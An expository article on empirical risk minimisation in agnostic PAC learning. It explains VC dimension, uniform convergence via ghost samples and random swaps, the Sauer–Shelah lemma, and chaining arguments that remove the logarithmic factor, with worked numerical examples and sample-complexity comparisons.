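# Empirical Risk Minimisation in Agnostic Learning: Worst-Case Optimality and the Gap to First-Order Bounds

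## What does it mean to learn as well as the best rule in a class?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) learns a classification rule from labelled examples by choosing, from a fixed set of candidate rules, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Statistical learning theory analyses mathematically how much worse than the best candidate the chosen rule can be on new data, and whether another method could come closer with the same number of examples. With no assumption about the data, no method beats ERM by more than a constant factor. But when one of the candidates is very accurate, ERM can fall short of what is possible. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed the first method whose guarantee is the best possible, up to a constant factor, however accurate the best candidate is.

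### Examples, rules and two kinds of error

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the set-up with medical scans. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a scan and the label y is +1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and −1 if it does not. The training sample S consists of n such pairs drawn independently from one distribution D, and future scans come from the same D. The learner does not know D and has only S to learn from.

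A rule h assigns +1 or −1 to every possible x. The hypothesis class H is the fixed set of rules with which the learner must compete: all neural networks of one architecture, say, or all cut-offs on a single blood measurement. Every rule has two errors:

- true error: er(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that h mislabels a new draw from D;
- sample error: er_S(h), the fraction of the n training examples that h mislabels.

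The learner can compute the sample error of any rule but not its true error. ERM uses the sample error instead and returns a rule in H that minimises it. The best error, τ, is the smallest true error of any rule in H.

Several rules in a class often tie for the fewest errors on a sample. Let H be the thresholds on a line, where the rule with threshold a assigns +1 to every x ≥ a and −1 to every smaller x. Suppose the sample has five points, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with labels −1, +1, −1, +1, +1. A threshold of 1.5 mislabels only the point at 3, and a threshold of 3.5 mislabels only the point at 2. No threshold does better, so ERM may return either, although the two rules disagree about every x between 1.5 and 3.5. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) makes the general point that the minimiser need not be unique, so "ERM" names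 a family of algorithms. A guarantee for ERM therefore has to hold even for the worst way of breaking ties.

### What the learner has to achieve

The excess error of a learner is the true error of the rule it outputs, minus τ. Subtracting τ leaves out the error that no rule in H can avoid.

In the realizable setting, some rule in H makes no mistakes, so τ = 0 and excess error equals error. This is a strong assumption for scans. The best error can be positive because the labels are noisy, with two indistinguishable scans carrying different labels. It can also be positive when every scan has one correct label but the true labelling rule is too complicated to belong to H, which is the case Ben-David and colleagues study. The agnostic setting covers all these cases because it assumes nothing about how labels arise. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) credits the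 agnostic model to Haussler in 1992 and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in 1994, and motivates it by noting that examples may be noisy or that there may be no reason to believe a target rule exists.

No learner is certain to achieve a small excess error, since the sample may be very unrepresentative. The standard guarantee therefore has two tolerances, where ε is the acceptable excess error and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. This is why the framework, which goes back to Valiant and to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) formally defines the agnostic version, in which a learner succeeds on H if there is a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D, a sample of at least n(ε, δ) examples gives excess error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such function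 is the learner's sample complexity.

That definition fixes the number of examples before the distribution D, so the number can depend on ε and δ but not on D. The same number must be enough for both the easiest distribution and the hardest. This is convenient for anyone who knows nothing about D, but it is also, as Sutherland remarks, an extremely pessimistic way to judge a learner.

Sample complexity counts examples, not computing time. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) relates the computing time of two optimal learners for the realizable setting to that of ERM, because both run ERM as a subroutine.

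### Measuring the size of a class

Some classes are harder to compete with than others. The difficulty depends on how freely the rules can label points, and the number of rules is a poor measure of it. For example, thresholds on a line are easy to learn even though there are infinitely many of them. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some rule in the class produces it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

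For thresholds, d = 1. Any single point can receive either label, depending on which side of it the threshold falls. With two points, no threshold gives +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one, so the class shatters no pair.

A less familiar class will matter more later. Let H contain every rule that assigns −1 to exactly d of u points and +1 to the rest, with u at least 2d. H shatters every set of d points. If a labelling of the set uses k minus signs, a rule in H can match it by placing its other d − k minus signs among the remaining u − d points, which always has room because u − d ≥ d. H shatters no set of d + 1 points, because no rule assigns −1 to d + 1 points, so its VC dimension is exactly d. With d = 10 and u = 1,000, the class has about 2.6 × 10²³ rules but a VC dimension of only 10.

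This class also shows why it matters which rules a learner may output. Suppose all 1,000 points are equally likely and every true label is +1. Each rule in H then errs on exactly ten points, so τ = 0.01. A proper learner, such as ERM, always outputs a rule from H, so its error here cannot be below 0.01. An improper learner may output any rule. It could return the rule that assigns +1 everywhere, which is not in H, and make no mistakes, giving it an excess error of −0.01. The definition of success allows this because H is only the standard of comparison.

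d governs learning because the labels of some shattered points carry no information about the labels of the others. Sutherland uses this to prove that, for any learner that outputs rules from H and sees at most d/2 examples, there is a realizable distribution on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class with infinite VC dimension is therefore not learnable in this sense at any sample size. If d is finite, ERM learns the class, and the remaining question is how fast.

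### From excess error to a number of examples

*Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) describes a PAC guarantee as a relation between the excess error, the probability of exceeding it and the sample size. Given any two, one can solve for the third. According to Sutherland, computer scientists tend to ask how many examples a given error requires, while statisticians tend to ask how much error a given number of examples leaves. The two forms are equivalent.

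Take the worst-case rate, the excess error that ERM guarantees for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where log is the natural logarithm and C is a constant, meaning a number that does not depend on d, n, δ, H or D. To get excess error at most ε, set this expression to be no larger than ε, square both sides and solve for n:

n ≥ C² (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

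Halving the excess error takes four times as many examples. The best bounds in the realizable setting instead have the form C(d + log(1/δ))/n. Such a bound is at most ε when n ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε, so halving the excess error takes only twice as many examples.

Suppose d = 10 and δ = 0.05, so that log(1/δ) is about 3 and d + log(1/δ) is about 13, and set C = 1 for comparison. With n = 100,000 examples, the worst-case rate is 0.0114, or a little over one percentage point. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 13 million examples, whereas a bound of the realizable form reaches 0.001 with 13,000.

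### What "optimal up to constants" leaves out

On the agnostic task, a learner's guarantee is its excess error, at the chosen n and δ, on the distribution where it does worst. The learner with the smallest guarantee is minimax-optimal. A learner whose guarantee is within a constant factor of the smallest is rate-optimal, or optimal up to constants. A proof of rate-optimality always needs an upper bound on the learner's excess error that holds for every distribution. It also needs a lower bound showing that every learner has about that much excess error on some distribution, which may differ from learner to learner.

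*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal sample complexity in the agnostic setting as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to constants, and ERM attains it.

The constants in these guarantees can be enormous. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives an explicit version for ERM, with a sample size of 2¹⁶(d + log(2/δ))/ε². For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about nine billion examples. Sutherland's notes give a cruder bound for ERM, which has an unnecessary logarithm of 1/ε but small constants, and it requires about 48 million examples in the same case. The bound with the better order gives the smaller sample size only when ε is below roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The constant 2¹⁶ comes from the proof, and ERM itself may need far fewer examples than either formula suggests. Mathiasen and colleagues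 have a constant of 2 × 10⁸ in front of their excess-error term, which leaves their bound far above 1, and therefore uninformative, at n = 100,000. Results of this kind describe how the need for data grows as ε shrinks or d rises, but they are not forecasts for a particular data set.

### The puzzle

In the realizable setting, ERM's guarantee requires on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and on some classes no proper learner can do better. Hanneke showed in 2016, building on work by Simon, that an improper learner needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which is optimal. ERM is therefore optimal when the data may be anything, but can be suboptimal when the data are as well behaved as possible. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025) call this "a curious phenomenon" in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*.

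The figures below, for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 with all constants set to 1, show how both statements can be true.

| Setting | Examples needed, up to constants | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: ERM, and the best possible | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 130,000 | 13,000,000 |
| Realizable: ERM, on its worst classes | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | 4,900 | 72,000 |
| Realizable: the best improper learners | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 1,300 | 13,000 |

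At ε = 0.001, ERM can need more than five times as many examples as necessary on realizable data, an excess of 59,000. But under the agnostic standard every learner may use 13 million examples, because some distributions require that many, and the excess is negligible by comparison. A learner can therefore be optimal over all distributions and still use more examples than necessary on all the easy ones, as long as it uses no more than the hard ones require.

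The hard distributions remain hard even after subtracting τ. Suppose a learner must choose between two rules, one of them better by ε. If the better rule never errs, a single mistake rules out the other, and that mistake should turn up within about 1/ε examples. If both rules err nearly half the time, a mistake rules out neither, so the learner has to count mistakes, and a difference of ε stands out from chance only after about 1/ε² examples. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner that for every d there is a class on which learning needs the full agnostic number of examples even without noise, when every x has one fixed label.

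Real problems often lie between the extremes, with a best rule that is good but not perfect. The worst-case rate is a loose standard for them. If τ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, a guaranteed excess of 0.0114 permits a learner to make more than twice as many mistakes as the best rule in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, therefore treat τ as a parameter and ask for a first-order bound, one that shrinks as τ shrinks. Lower bounds that go back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi rule out anything of smaller order than

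√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

At τ = 0 only the second term remains, which is the optimal realizable rate. When τ is a fixed fraction such as 1/4, the square root dominates and gives the worst-case rate. In the running case the expression is about 0.0013, a ninth of the worst-case figure, so a learner that attained it with a constant near 1 would err on about 1.13% of new examples where the best rule errs on 1%. The corresponding number of examples is of order (d + log(1/δ))(τ/ε² + 1/ε). For ε = 0.001 that is about 143,000, compared with 13 million in the agnostic row. ERM achieves most of this reduction without knowing τ, but on some classes it and every other proper learner miss the optimal order by a logarithmic factor.

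## How does counting mistakes on a sample give ERM a guarantee?

ERM ranks rules by their sample error, but its guarantee concerns true error. For a single rule the two usually differ a little, because a sample can contain unusually many or few of the examples that the rule mislabels. If the difference is small for all rules in H at once, a property called uniform convergence, then ERM picks a rule whose true error is close to the lowest in H. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that uniform convergence holds under every distribution if the number of ways H can label n points grows only polynomially with n. Their argument is still the standard way to prove a guarantee for ERM.

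### From sample error to excess error

Let h* be a rule in H with true error τ, let ĥ be the rule that ERM returns, and let Δ be the largest gap |er_S(h) − er(h)| over all rules h in H. Then

er(ĥ) ≤ er_S(ĥ) + Δ ≤ er_S(h*) + Δ ≤ er(h*) + 2Δ = τ + 2Δ.

The outer inequalities follow from the definition of Δ, applied once to ĥ and once to h*. The middle one holds because no rule in H makes fewer mistakes on S than ĥ. ERM's excess error is therefore at most 2Δ, however it breaks ties. Anthony and Bartlett (2009) point out in *Neural Network Learning* that if no rule attains τ exactly, the same argument works with a rule whose error is arbitrarily close to τ.

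The two uses of Δ are not equally demanding. The rule h* depends on the distribution D but not on the sample, so its sample error is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean τ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives for any such fixed rule h

Pr[|er_S(h) − er(h)| > t] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With n = 100,000, the gap for one fixed rule is at most 0.0043 with probability 0.95. Sutherland uses only this inequality for h*.

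A bound for a rule fixed in advance isn't enough for ĥ, because ERM picks ĥ after looking at S. A rule with a low sample error is more likely than others to have a sample error below its true error by chance. Since ĥ could be any rule in H, the proof has to control the gap between sample error and true error for all of them.

### A finite class

Suppose H has N rules. The probability that at least one of them has a gap above t is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities. This step is called the union bound, and it gives

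Pr[Δ > t] ≤ 2N exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ √((log N + log(2/δ))/(2n)).

The bound depends on N only through log N, because each separate probability falls exponentially as t² rises. For the class from the previous section whose rules assign −1 to exactly 10 of 1,000 points, log N is 54. In the running case this gives Δ ≤ 0.017, so ERM's excess error is at most 0.034.

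For an infinite class the sum is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound can also be loose for finite classes. If the same class has u points instead of 1,000, log N grows roughly like 10 log u while the VC dimension stays at 10. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the less artificial example of linear separators on k binary inputs. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) of these rules, so a bound based on log N requires a number of examples that grows like k², even though their VC dimension is at most k + 1.

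The union bound overcounts because it adds the probabilities of the bad events as if no two could happen together. Thresholds at 1.5 and 1.5001 mislabel almost the same examples, so if one has a large gap on a sample, the other almost certainly does too.

This kind of overlap doesn't give a guarantee for every infinite class. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let every true label be +1, and let H contain every rule that assigns +1 on an open subset of the interval and −1 elsewhere. One rule in H assigns +1 everywhere, so τ = 0. But ERM may return the rule that assigns +1 only within a tiny distance of each sampled point. For every n, that rule makes no mistakes on the sample but has a true error close to 1. A proof for infinite classes must therefore use some property of thresholds that open sets don't share.

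### A second sample in place of the true error

The error er(h) is hard to bound because it depends on what h does at every possible x. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with the error on a finite set of points, a second sample S′ of n examples drawn from D independently of S. The learner never sees S′, which is often called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof.

Suppose S is a bad sample, meaning that some rule h in H has a gap above t on it. Choose one such rule. Since S′ is independent of S, this h is a fixed rule as far as S′ is concerned. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds large deviations through the variance, then puts the probability that er_S′(h) lies more than t/2 from er(h) at no more than 1/(nt²). If n ≥ 2/t², that is at most one half. So at least half the time er_S′(h) is within t/2 of the true error while er_S(h) is more than t away from it, and the two sample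 errors differ by more than t/2. Hence

Pr[some h has |er_S(h) − er(h)| > t] ≤ 2 Pr[some h has |er_S(h) − er_S′(h)| > t/2].

The right-hand side depends only on how H behaves on 2n points. The condition n ≥ 2/t² does not restrict the result, because for smaller n the final bound exceeds 1 and so holds trivially.

### Random swaps

We pair the first example of S with the first example of S′, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same D, so swapping does not change the distribution of the two samples or the probability of a large difference. We can therefore fix the 2n examples, whatever they are, and consider only the randomness of the coins, so the rest of the argument does not depend on D.

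For one rule h, let aᵢ be 1 if h mislabels the i-th example of S and 0 otherwise, and define bᵢ in the same way for S′. After the swaps, the difference between the two sample errors is

(1/n) Σ σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every term in the sum is 0, +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average exceeds t/2 in size by 2 exp(−nt²/8).

Suppose h makes 1,000 mistakes on S and 6,000 on S′, with n = 100,000 and never two mistakes in the same pair. The sample errors then differ by 0.05. Swapping assigns each of the 7,000 mistakes to S or S′ by a coin toss, so a split this uneven is like getting only 1,000 heads in 7,000 tosses. With t/2 = 0.05, the bound on its probability is about 10⁻⁵⁴. Pairs in which h makes no mistake add nothing to the sum, but this form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound however many of them there are,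 even though they are most of the pairs when h is accurate.

The original proof used all (2n)! orderings of the double sample instead of swaps within pairs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis left out the corresponding probability estimate, describing it as simple but long. *Proof of the VC Inequality* (Lin and Abu-Mostafa, 2008) supplies it. According to Anthony and Bartlett, later authors noticed that swaps made this and similar proofs easier.

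### Counting labellings instead of rules

With the 2n examples fixed, two rules that label all of them identically have the same aᵢ and bᵢ, and so the same difference after every swap. The union bound therefore has to cover only one rule for each distinct labelling of the 2n points, and there are finitely many labellings even when the class is infinite.

The growth function G(m) is the largest number of different labellings that H produces on any m points. For thresholds, G(m) = m + 1, since all that matters is how many of the points lie below the threshold. For open sets, G(m) = 2^m, because some open set picks out any chosen subset of the points. The union bound over labellings, together with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, gives the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality:

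Pr[Δ > t] ≤ 2 × G(2n) × 2 exp(−nt²/8) = 4 G(2n) exp(−nt²/8).

If G(2n) is 2^(2n), this bound exceeds 1 for every t up to 1, so it gives no guarantee. If G(2n) is polynomial in n, the exponential factor shrinks faster than G(2n) grows, so the bound goes to 0 as n increases for any fixed t > 0.

By definition, G(m) = 2^m as long as m is at most the VC dimension d. Beyond d the growth slows abruptly. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that

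G(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Anthony and Bartlett report that Erdős posed the question of how fast G can grow in 1970 and that Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis answered it independently. The 1971 paper states its bound in the slightly weaker form m^(d+1) + 1.

*Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) derives the lemma from a result due to Pajor: on any finite set of points, H produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets that it shatters. For example, thresholds on three points produce four labellings and shatter four subsets (the empty set and the three single points).

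The proof shows, by induction on the number of labellings, that H produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets. If there is only one labelling, the bound holds because every class shatters the empty set. If there are more, some point x receives both labels, and H splits into the rules that assign +1 to x and those that assign −1. The two parts have no labelling in common, and each produces fewer labellings than H, so by induction each produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets. Adding these two bounds counts a subset T once if only one part shatters it and twice if both do. H shatters T in either case. If both parts shatter T, H also shatters T together with x, since one part supplies every labelling of T with x positive and the other every labelling with x negative. Neither part shatters this larger set, because x has a constant label within each part, so the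 larger set accounts for the second count of T. The total is therefore at most the number of subsets that H shatters. None of these has more than d points, which gives the lemma.

For m ≥ d, a short calculation puts the sum into a more convenient form. Multiply the i-th term by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, and extend the sum from d to m. By the binomial theorem the result is (m/d)^d (1 + d/m)^m, and since 1 + z ≤ e^z for every z,

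G(m) ≤ (em/d)^d.

In the running case, the 2n = 200,000 points can be labelled in about 10^60,206 ways, but a class of VC dimension 10 produces at most about 2 × 10⁴⁷ of these labellings. For t = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵, small enough that the probability of a gap above 0.1 anywhere in the class is less than one in two million.

### The guarantee and its size

Replacing G(2n) by (2en/d)^d, setting the bound equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

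Δ ≤ √(8(d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ))/n).

Doubling this gives the guarantee for ERM in Anthony and Bartlett's book:

excess error ≤ √(32(d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ))/n).

The bound on the largest gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its error rate on new examples is of order √((d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n). For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, d log(2en/d) is 109.0 and log(4/δ) is 4.4. The largest gap is then at most 0.095, and ERM's excess error is at most twice that, or 0.19. If the best rule errs on 1% of new examples, the theorem guarantees only that ERM's rule errs on at most about 20%.

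Much of that figure comes from the proof. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to h*, and the uniform bound only to ĥ, brings the guarantee down to about 0.10, because the second gap shrinks from 0.095 to 0.004. The ghost sample is also expensive. For a fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality has the exponent −2nt², whereas the final bound has −nt²/8. The sixteenfold loss in the exponent makes the permitted gap four times as large. Sutherland avoids most of this loss by first bounding the average of the largest gap and then adding a term for its fluctuation around the average. The result is

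excess error ≤ √(2d(log(n/d) + 1)/n) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n),

which is 0.054 in the running case. That is still more than the 0.034 that simple counting gave for the class on 1,000 points. The bound through d becomes the better one for that class only when it has more than about six million points.

Higher confidence, by contrast, raises the bound only slightly. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises Anthony and Bartlett's bound from 0.19 to 0.20, because δ appears inside a logarithm that is added to the much larger term in d.

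To turn the guarantee into a sample complexity, require the bound to be at most ε:

n ≥ (32/ε²)(d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)).

Here n appears on both sides. Anthony and Bartlett remove it from the right with the inequality log n ≤ an − log a − 1, which holds for every positive a. Choosing a = ε²/(64d) makes the term in n on the right equal to n/2, and moving it to the left leaves a condition that holds whenever

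n ≥ (64/ε²)(2d log(12/ε) + log(4/δ)).

The number of examples is therefore of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². For ε = 0.01, the explicit formula gives about 94 million examples, while solving the previous inequality numerically gives about 57 million.

These bounds hold for every distribution because G counts labellings on the worst possible set of points. On a particular distribution, H may produce far fewer. If x takes only five values, even the class of open sets produces at most 32 labellings, so uniform convergence holds despite its infinite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a given distribution, uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on a random sample of n points, divided by n, tends to zero.

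The theorem's one technical condition is that the events in its proof must have well-defined probabilities. Blumer and colleagues describe a class of VC dimension 1 on which ERM fails because this condition does not hold. Under the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets, the points of [0, 1] can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let H contain the rule that assigns −1 everywhere and, for each point, the rule that assigns +1 from that point onwards in this order. Suppose x is uniform and every true label is −1. ERM may return a rule that switches to +1 just after the last sampled point in the order. This rule makes no mistakes on the sample but mislabels all but countably many points, so its true error is 1. Half-spaces, rectangles and practically every other class used in machine learning meet the condition.

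### Where the logarithm enters

Compared with the worst-case rate √((d + log(1/δ))/n), the bound has an extra factor of log(n/d) multiplying d. In the running example, log(2en/d) is 10.9, so the factor has the same effect as raising the dimension from 10 to 109. It comes from the union bound over labellings, which contributes the term log G(2n).

A sharper count of labellings would not remove the logarithmic factor. Suppose the class is again the rules that assign −1 to exactly d of u points, and fix any m of the points, with m at most u − d. The class produces every labelling of these m points with at most d minus signs, because any remaining minus signs can go on the other u − m points. The number of such labellings equals the upper bound in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. It is at least (m/d)^d, so its logarithm is at least d log(m/d).

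The union bound is wasteful because it treats all these labellings as separate risks. Two labellings that differ at only one of the 200,000 points give values of er_S − er_S′ that differ by at most 0.00001, whereas the proof is concerned with differences of nearly 0.05. If one labelling stays below that level, the other in effect does too, but the union bound adds a full failure probability for each. The same overcounting made the bound useless for infinite classes, though here the number of labellings is finite. Chaining removes the logarithm by handling similar labellings together.

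## How is the last logarithm removed from the worst-case bound?

Suppose two rules g and h disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 sample points. When fair coins decide the signs, a sum of 100,000 terms ±1 typically has size about √100,000, or 316. The difference between the sums for g and h involves only the 1,000 points where they disagree, so it has size about √1,000, or 32. Once a proof has bounded the deviation of g, the extra allowance for h is only about a tenth as large.

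Chaining uses this overlap, which the union bound does not use. It approximates each rule through successively finer covers and bounds only the small difference between one approximation and the next. This gives the worst-case rate, with no logarithm multiplying d.

### Fitting random signs

As in Sutherland's proof, we first bound the average of the largest gap and bring in the confidence level δ later. Hoeffding's inequality covers h*, so the only gaps that matter are those where a rule's sample error is below its true error.

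The ghost sample and the random swaps work for averages too. With aᵢ(h) again recording whether h mislabels the i-th example, and σᵢ the i-th coin toss, they give

E max [er(h) − er_S(h)] ≤ 2 E max (1/n) Σ σᵢ aᵢ(h),

where E denotes the average and each maximum runs over all h in H. The factor 2 appears because the swapped difference splits into one sum for S and one for the ghost sample, and the two have the same distribution.

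Since aᵢ(h) = (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2, and since multiplying a fair coin toss by yᵢ leaves it a fair coin toss, the right-hand side equals the average over samples of

R = E max (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ),

where E now averages over the coin tosses only. R is the Rademacher average of H on the sample. It measures how well the class can fit random labels. If the best rule mislabels a fraction q of the coin-toss labels, the maximum is 1 − 2q. A class with a single rule has R = 0, and a class that shatters the whole sample has R = 1. Thresholds on two points can match three of the four possible sign patterns exactly, and get one of two signs right on the fourth, so R = 3/4.

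In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) used such averages as data-dependent estimates of a class's complexity and proved error bounds in terms of them. A learner can estimate R by replacing the labels in its sample with coin tosses, running ERM and measuring how well the result fits them. The estimate may be small on an easy distribution, but the worst-case rate requires a bound on R that holds for every sample.

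Any such bound must be at least of order √(d/n). Suppose the sample consists of d shattered points, each repeated n/d times. Some rule in H then matches the majority of the coin tosses at every point, which makes R about 0.8 √(d/n), or 0.008 in the running case of d = 10 and n = 100,000. The question is whether R can exceed this by a logarithmic factor.

The union bound leaves that possibility open. Take N sums of the form (1/n) Σ σᵢcᵢ, each with its own coefficients cᵢ, and suppose that the mean of the cᵢ² is at most s² in every sum. Let X be the largest of them. For any λ > 0, exp(λ E X) is at most the sum of the N averages of the exponentials, which is at most N exp(λ²s²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives

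E X ≤ s √(2 log N/n).

The coefficients h(xᵢ) are all ±1, so s = 1. The number of labellings, N, is at most (en/d)^d, so the inequality gives R ≤ √(2d(log(n/d) + 1)/n). This is the first term of Sutherland's bound, and it equals 0.045 in the running case. Removing the logarithm requires applying the inequality to fewer rules or to sums with a smaller s.

### Covers whose size does not depend on n

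The distance u between two rules is the square root of the fraction of sample points on which they disagree, so rules at distance 0.1 disagree on 1% of the sample. The square root is convenient because it makes the distance equal to the value of s for the difference σᵢ(aᵢ(g) − aᵢ(h)). The covering number N(u) is the smallest number of rules such that every rule in H lies within distance u of one of them.

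We can build a cover of H by picking rules one at a time, each more than u away from all those already picked. When no more can be picked, the chosen rules cover H. So it is enough to bound the size of a packing, a set of rules that are all more than u apart from each other.

A short argument that goes back to Dudley shows why the bound does not depend on n. Suppose N rules pairwise disagree on at least a fraction r of the sample, and draw m of the sample points at random. A given pair agrees on all m points with probability at most (1 − r)^m ≤ e^(−rm). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if m is at least (2 log N)/r, some choice of m points distinguishes all N rules. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, N is then at most (em/d)^d. Since m depends on r and log N but not on n, solving for N gives a bound of the form ((C/r) log(C/r))^d.

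Haussler's packing bound, published in 1995, removes the inner logarithm:

N ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/r)^d.

The proof estimates in two ways how predictable a rule's labels are. Choose one of the N rules uniformly at random, reveal its labels at m − 1 random sample points, and consider its label at one more. A VC dimension of d makes this label fairly predictable: its variance given the revealed labels is at most d/m on average. But the rules are far apart, which works in the opposite direction. Any two rules with the same revealed labels still disagree on a fraction r of the sample, so the variance can be small only if the revealed labels nearly identify the rule. With at most M = (em/d)^d labellings of the revealed points, the average variance is at least (r/2)(1 − M/N). Comparing the two estimates gives

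1 − M/N ≤ 2d/(rm).

For m close to 2(d + 1)/r, the right-hand side is d/(d + 1). Hence N ≤ (d + 1)M, and substituting for M gives the stated bound. The power d cannot be lowered, because if the points form d separate blocks and a rule may use a different threshold in each, the class contains a packing of about (1/(2er))^d rules, provided that r is well above d/n.

With r = u², and since e(d + 1) ≤ (2e)^d, the packing bound implies

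log N(u) ≤ 2d log(2e/u).

For d = 10, about 7 × 10²⁸ rules are enough for every rule in H to agree with at least one of them on at least 99% of the sample, whether the sample has a hundred thousand points or a trillion. Over the same range of sample sizes, the Sauer–Shelah bound on the number of labellings rises from about 10⁴⁴ to about 10¹¹⁴.

### From one cover to a chain of covers

A single cover only halves the logarithmic factor if we apply the union bound to its members and accept a small error for every other rule. If every rule disagrees with some member of the cover on at most a fraction t of the sample, the sample errors of the two differ by at most t. To get a gap of order √(d/n), t must be about that small too. The logarithm of the cover's size is then about d log(1/t), or (d/2) log(n/d).

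Chaining uses covers T₁, T₂, T₃, … at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, together with a set T₀ that contains a single rule. Each member of a cover is linked to the nearest member of the next coarser one. Once the distance is below 1/√n, rules within that distance agree on the entire sample, so the cover includes every labelling and the series can stop. The links lead from any rule h back to T₀, so the sum for h equals the differences along the links plus the sum for the rule in T₀, and that last sum has average zero.

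The maximum over all h is at most the total of the maxima at the separate levels. Level j has N(2^(−j)) links, and each has length at most 2 × 2^(−j). The inequality for N sums then gives

E max (1/n) Σ σᵢ aᵢ(h) ≤ (1/√n) Σⱼ 2 × 2^(−j) √(2 log N(2^(−j))).

The table shows the terms for d = 10 and n = 100,000, each doubled to give its contribution to the bound on the average largest gap.

| Distance u | Largest disagreement | Size of cover, at most about | Contribution to the bound |
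|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 10¹⁵ | 0.052 |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | 10²¹ | 0.031 |
| 1/8 | 1.6% | 10²⁷ | 0.018 |
| 1/16 | 0.39% | 10³³ | 0.010 |
| 1/32 | 0.10% | 10³⁹ | 0.005 |
| All finer levels | | | 0.006 |

Each halving of the distance multiplies the bound on the cover's size by 4¹⁰, about a million, but this adds only 14 to the logarithm, and the square root in the formula reduces the effect further. The links also become half as long, so the contributions fall by nearly half at each of the finer levels. Their total of 0.122 stays finite however many levels there are. The union bound, by contrast, combines the number of labellings at the finest level with the deviation of a whole rule.

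For general d, an integral takes the place of the sum. N(u) falls as u rises, so the sum of 2^(−j) √(log N(2^(−j))) is at most twice the area under √(log N(u)) between 0 and 1. Haussler's bound makes this area at most

∫₀¹ √(2d log(2e/u)) du.

The integrand tends to infinity as u approaches 0, but slowly enough for the area to be finite. To see this, note that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and that log(1/u) has average 1 over the interval. The integral is therefore at most √(2d(log(2e) + 1)), or about 2.32 √d. Collecting the factors gives

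E max [er(h) − er_S(h)] ≤ 27 √(d/n).

The sample size n now appears only under the square root.

### Adding the confidence term

ERM's guarantee has to hold with probability 1 − δ, so the largest gap must stay close to its average. McDiarmid's inequality shows that it does. The inequality applies to any function of n independent inputs whose value changes by at most c when one input changes. Such a function exceeds its average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). Replacing one example changes every sample error by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. With c = 1/n, the probability is at most exp(−2nt²), the same bound as for a single fixed rule.

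Use half of δ for the largest gap and half for the sample error of h*. Each adds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), and the total is

excess error ≤ 27 √(d/n) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

This is at most ε whenever

n ≥ (27 √d + √(2 log(2/δ)))²/ε².

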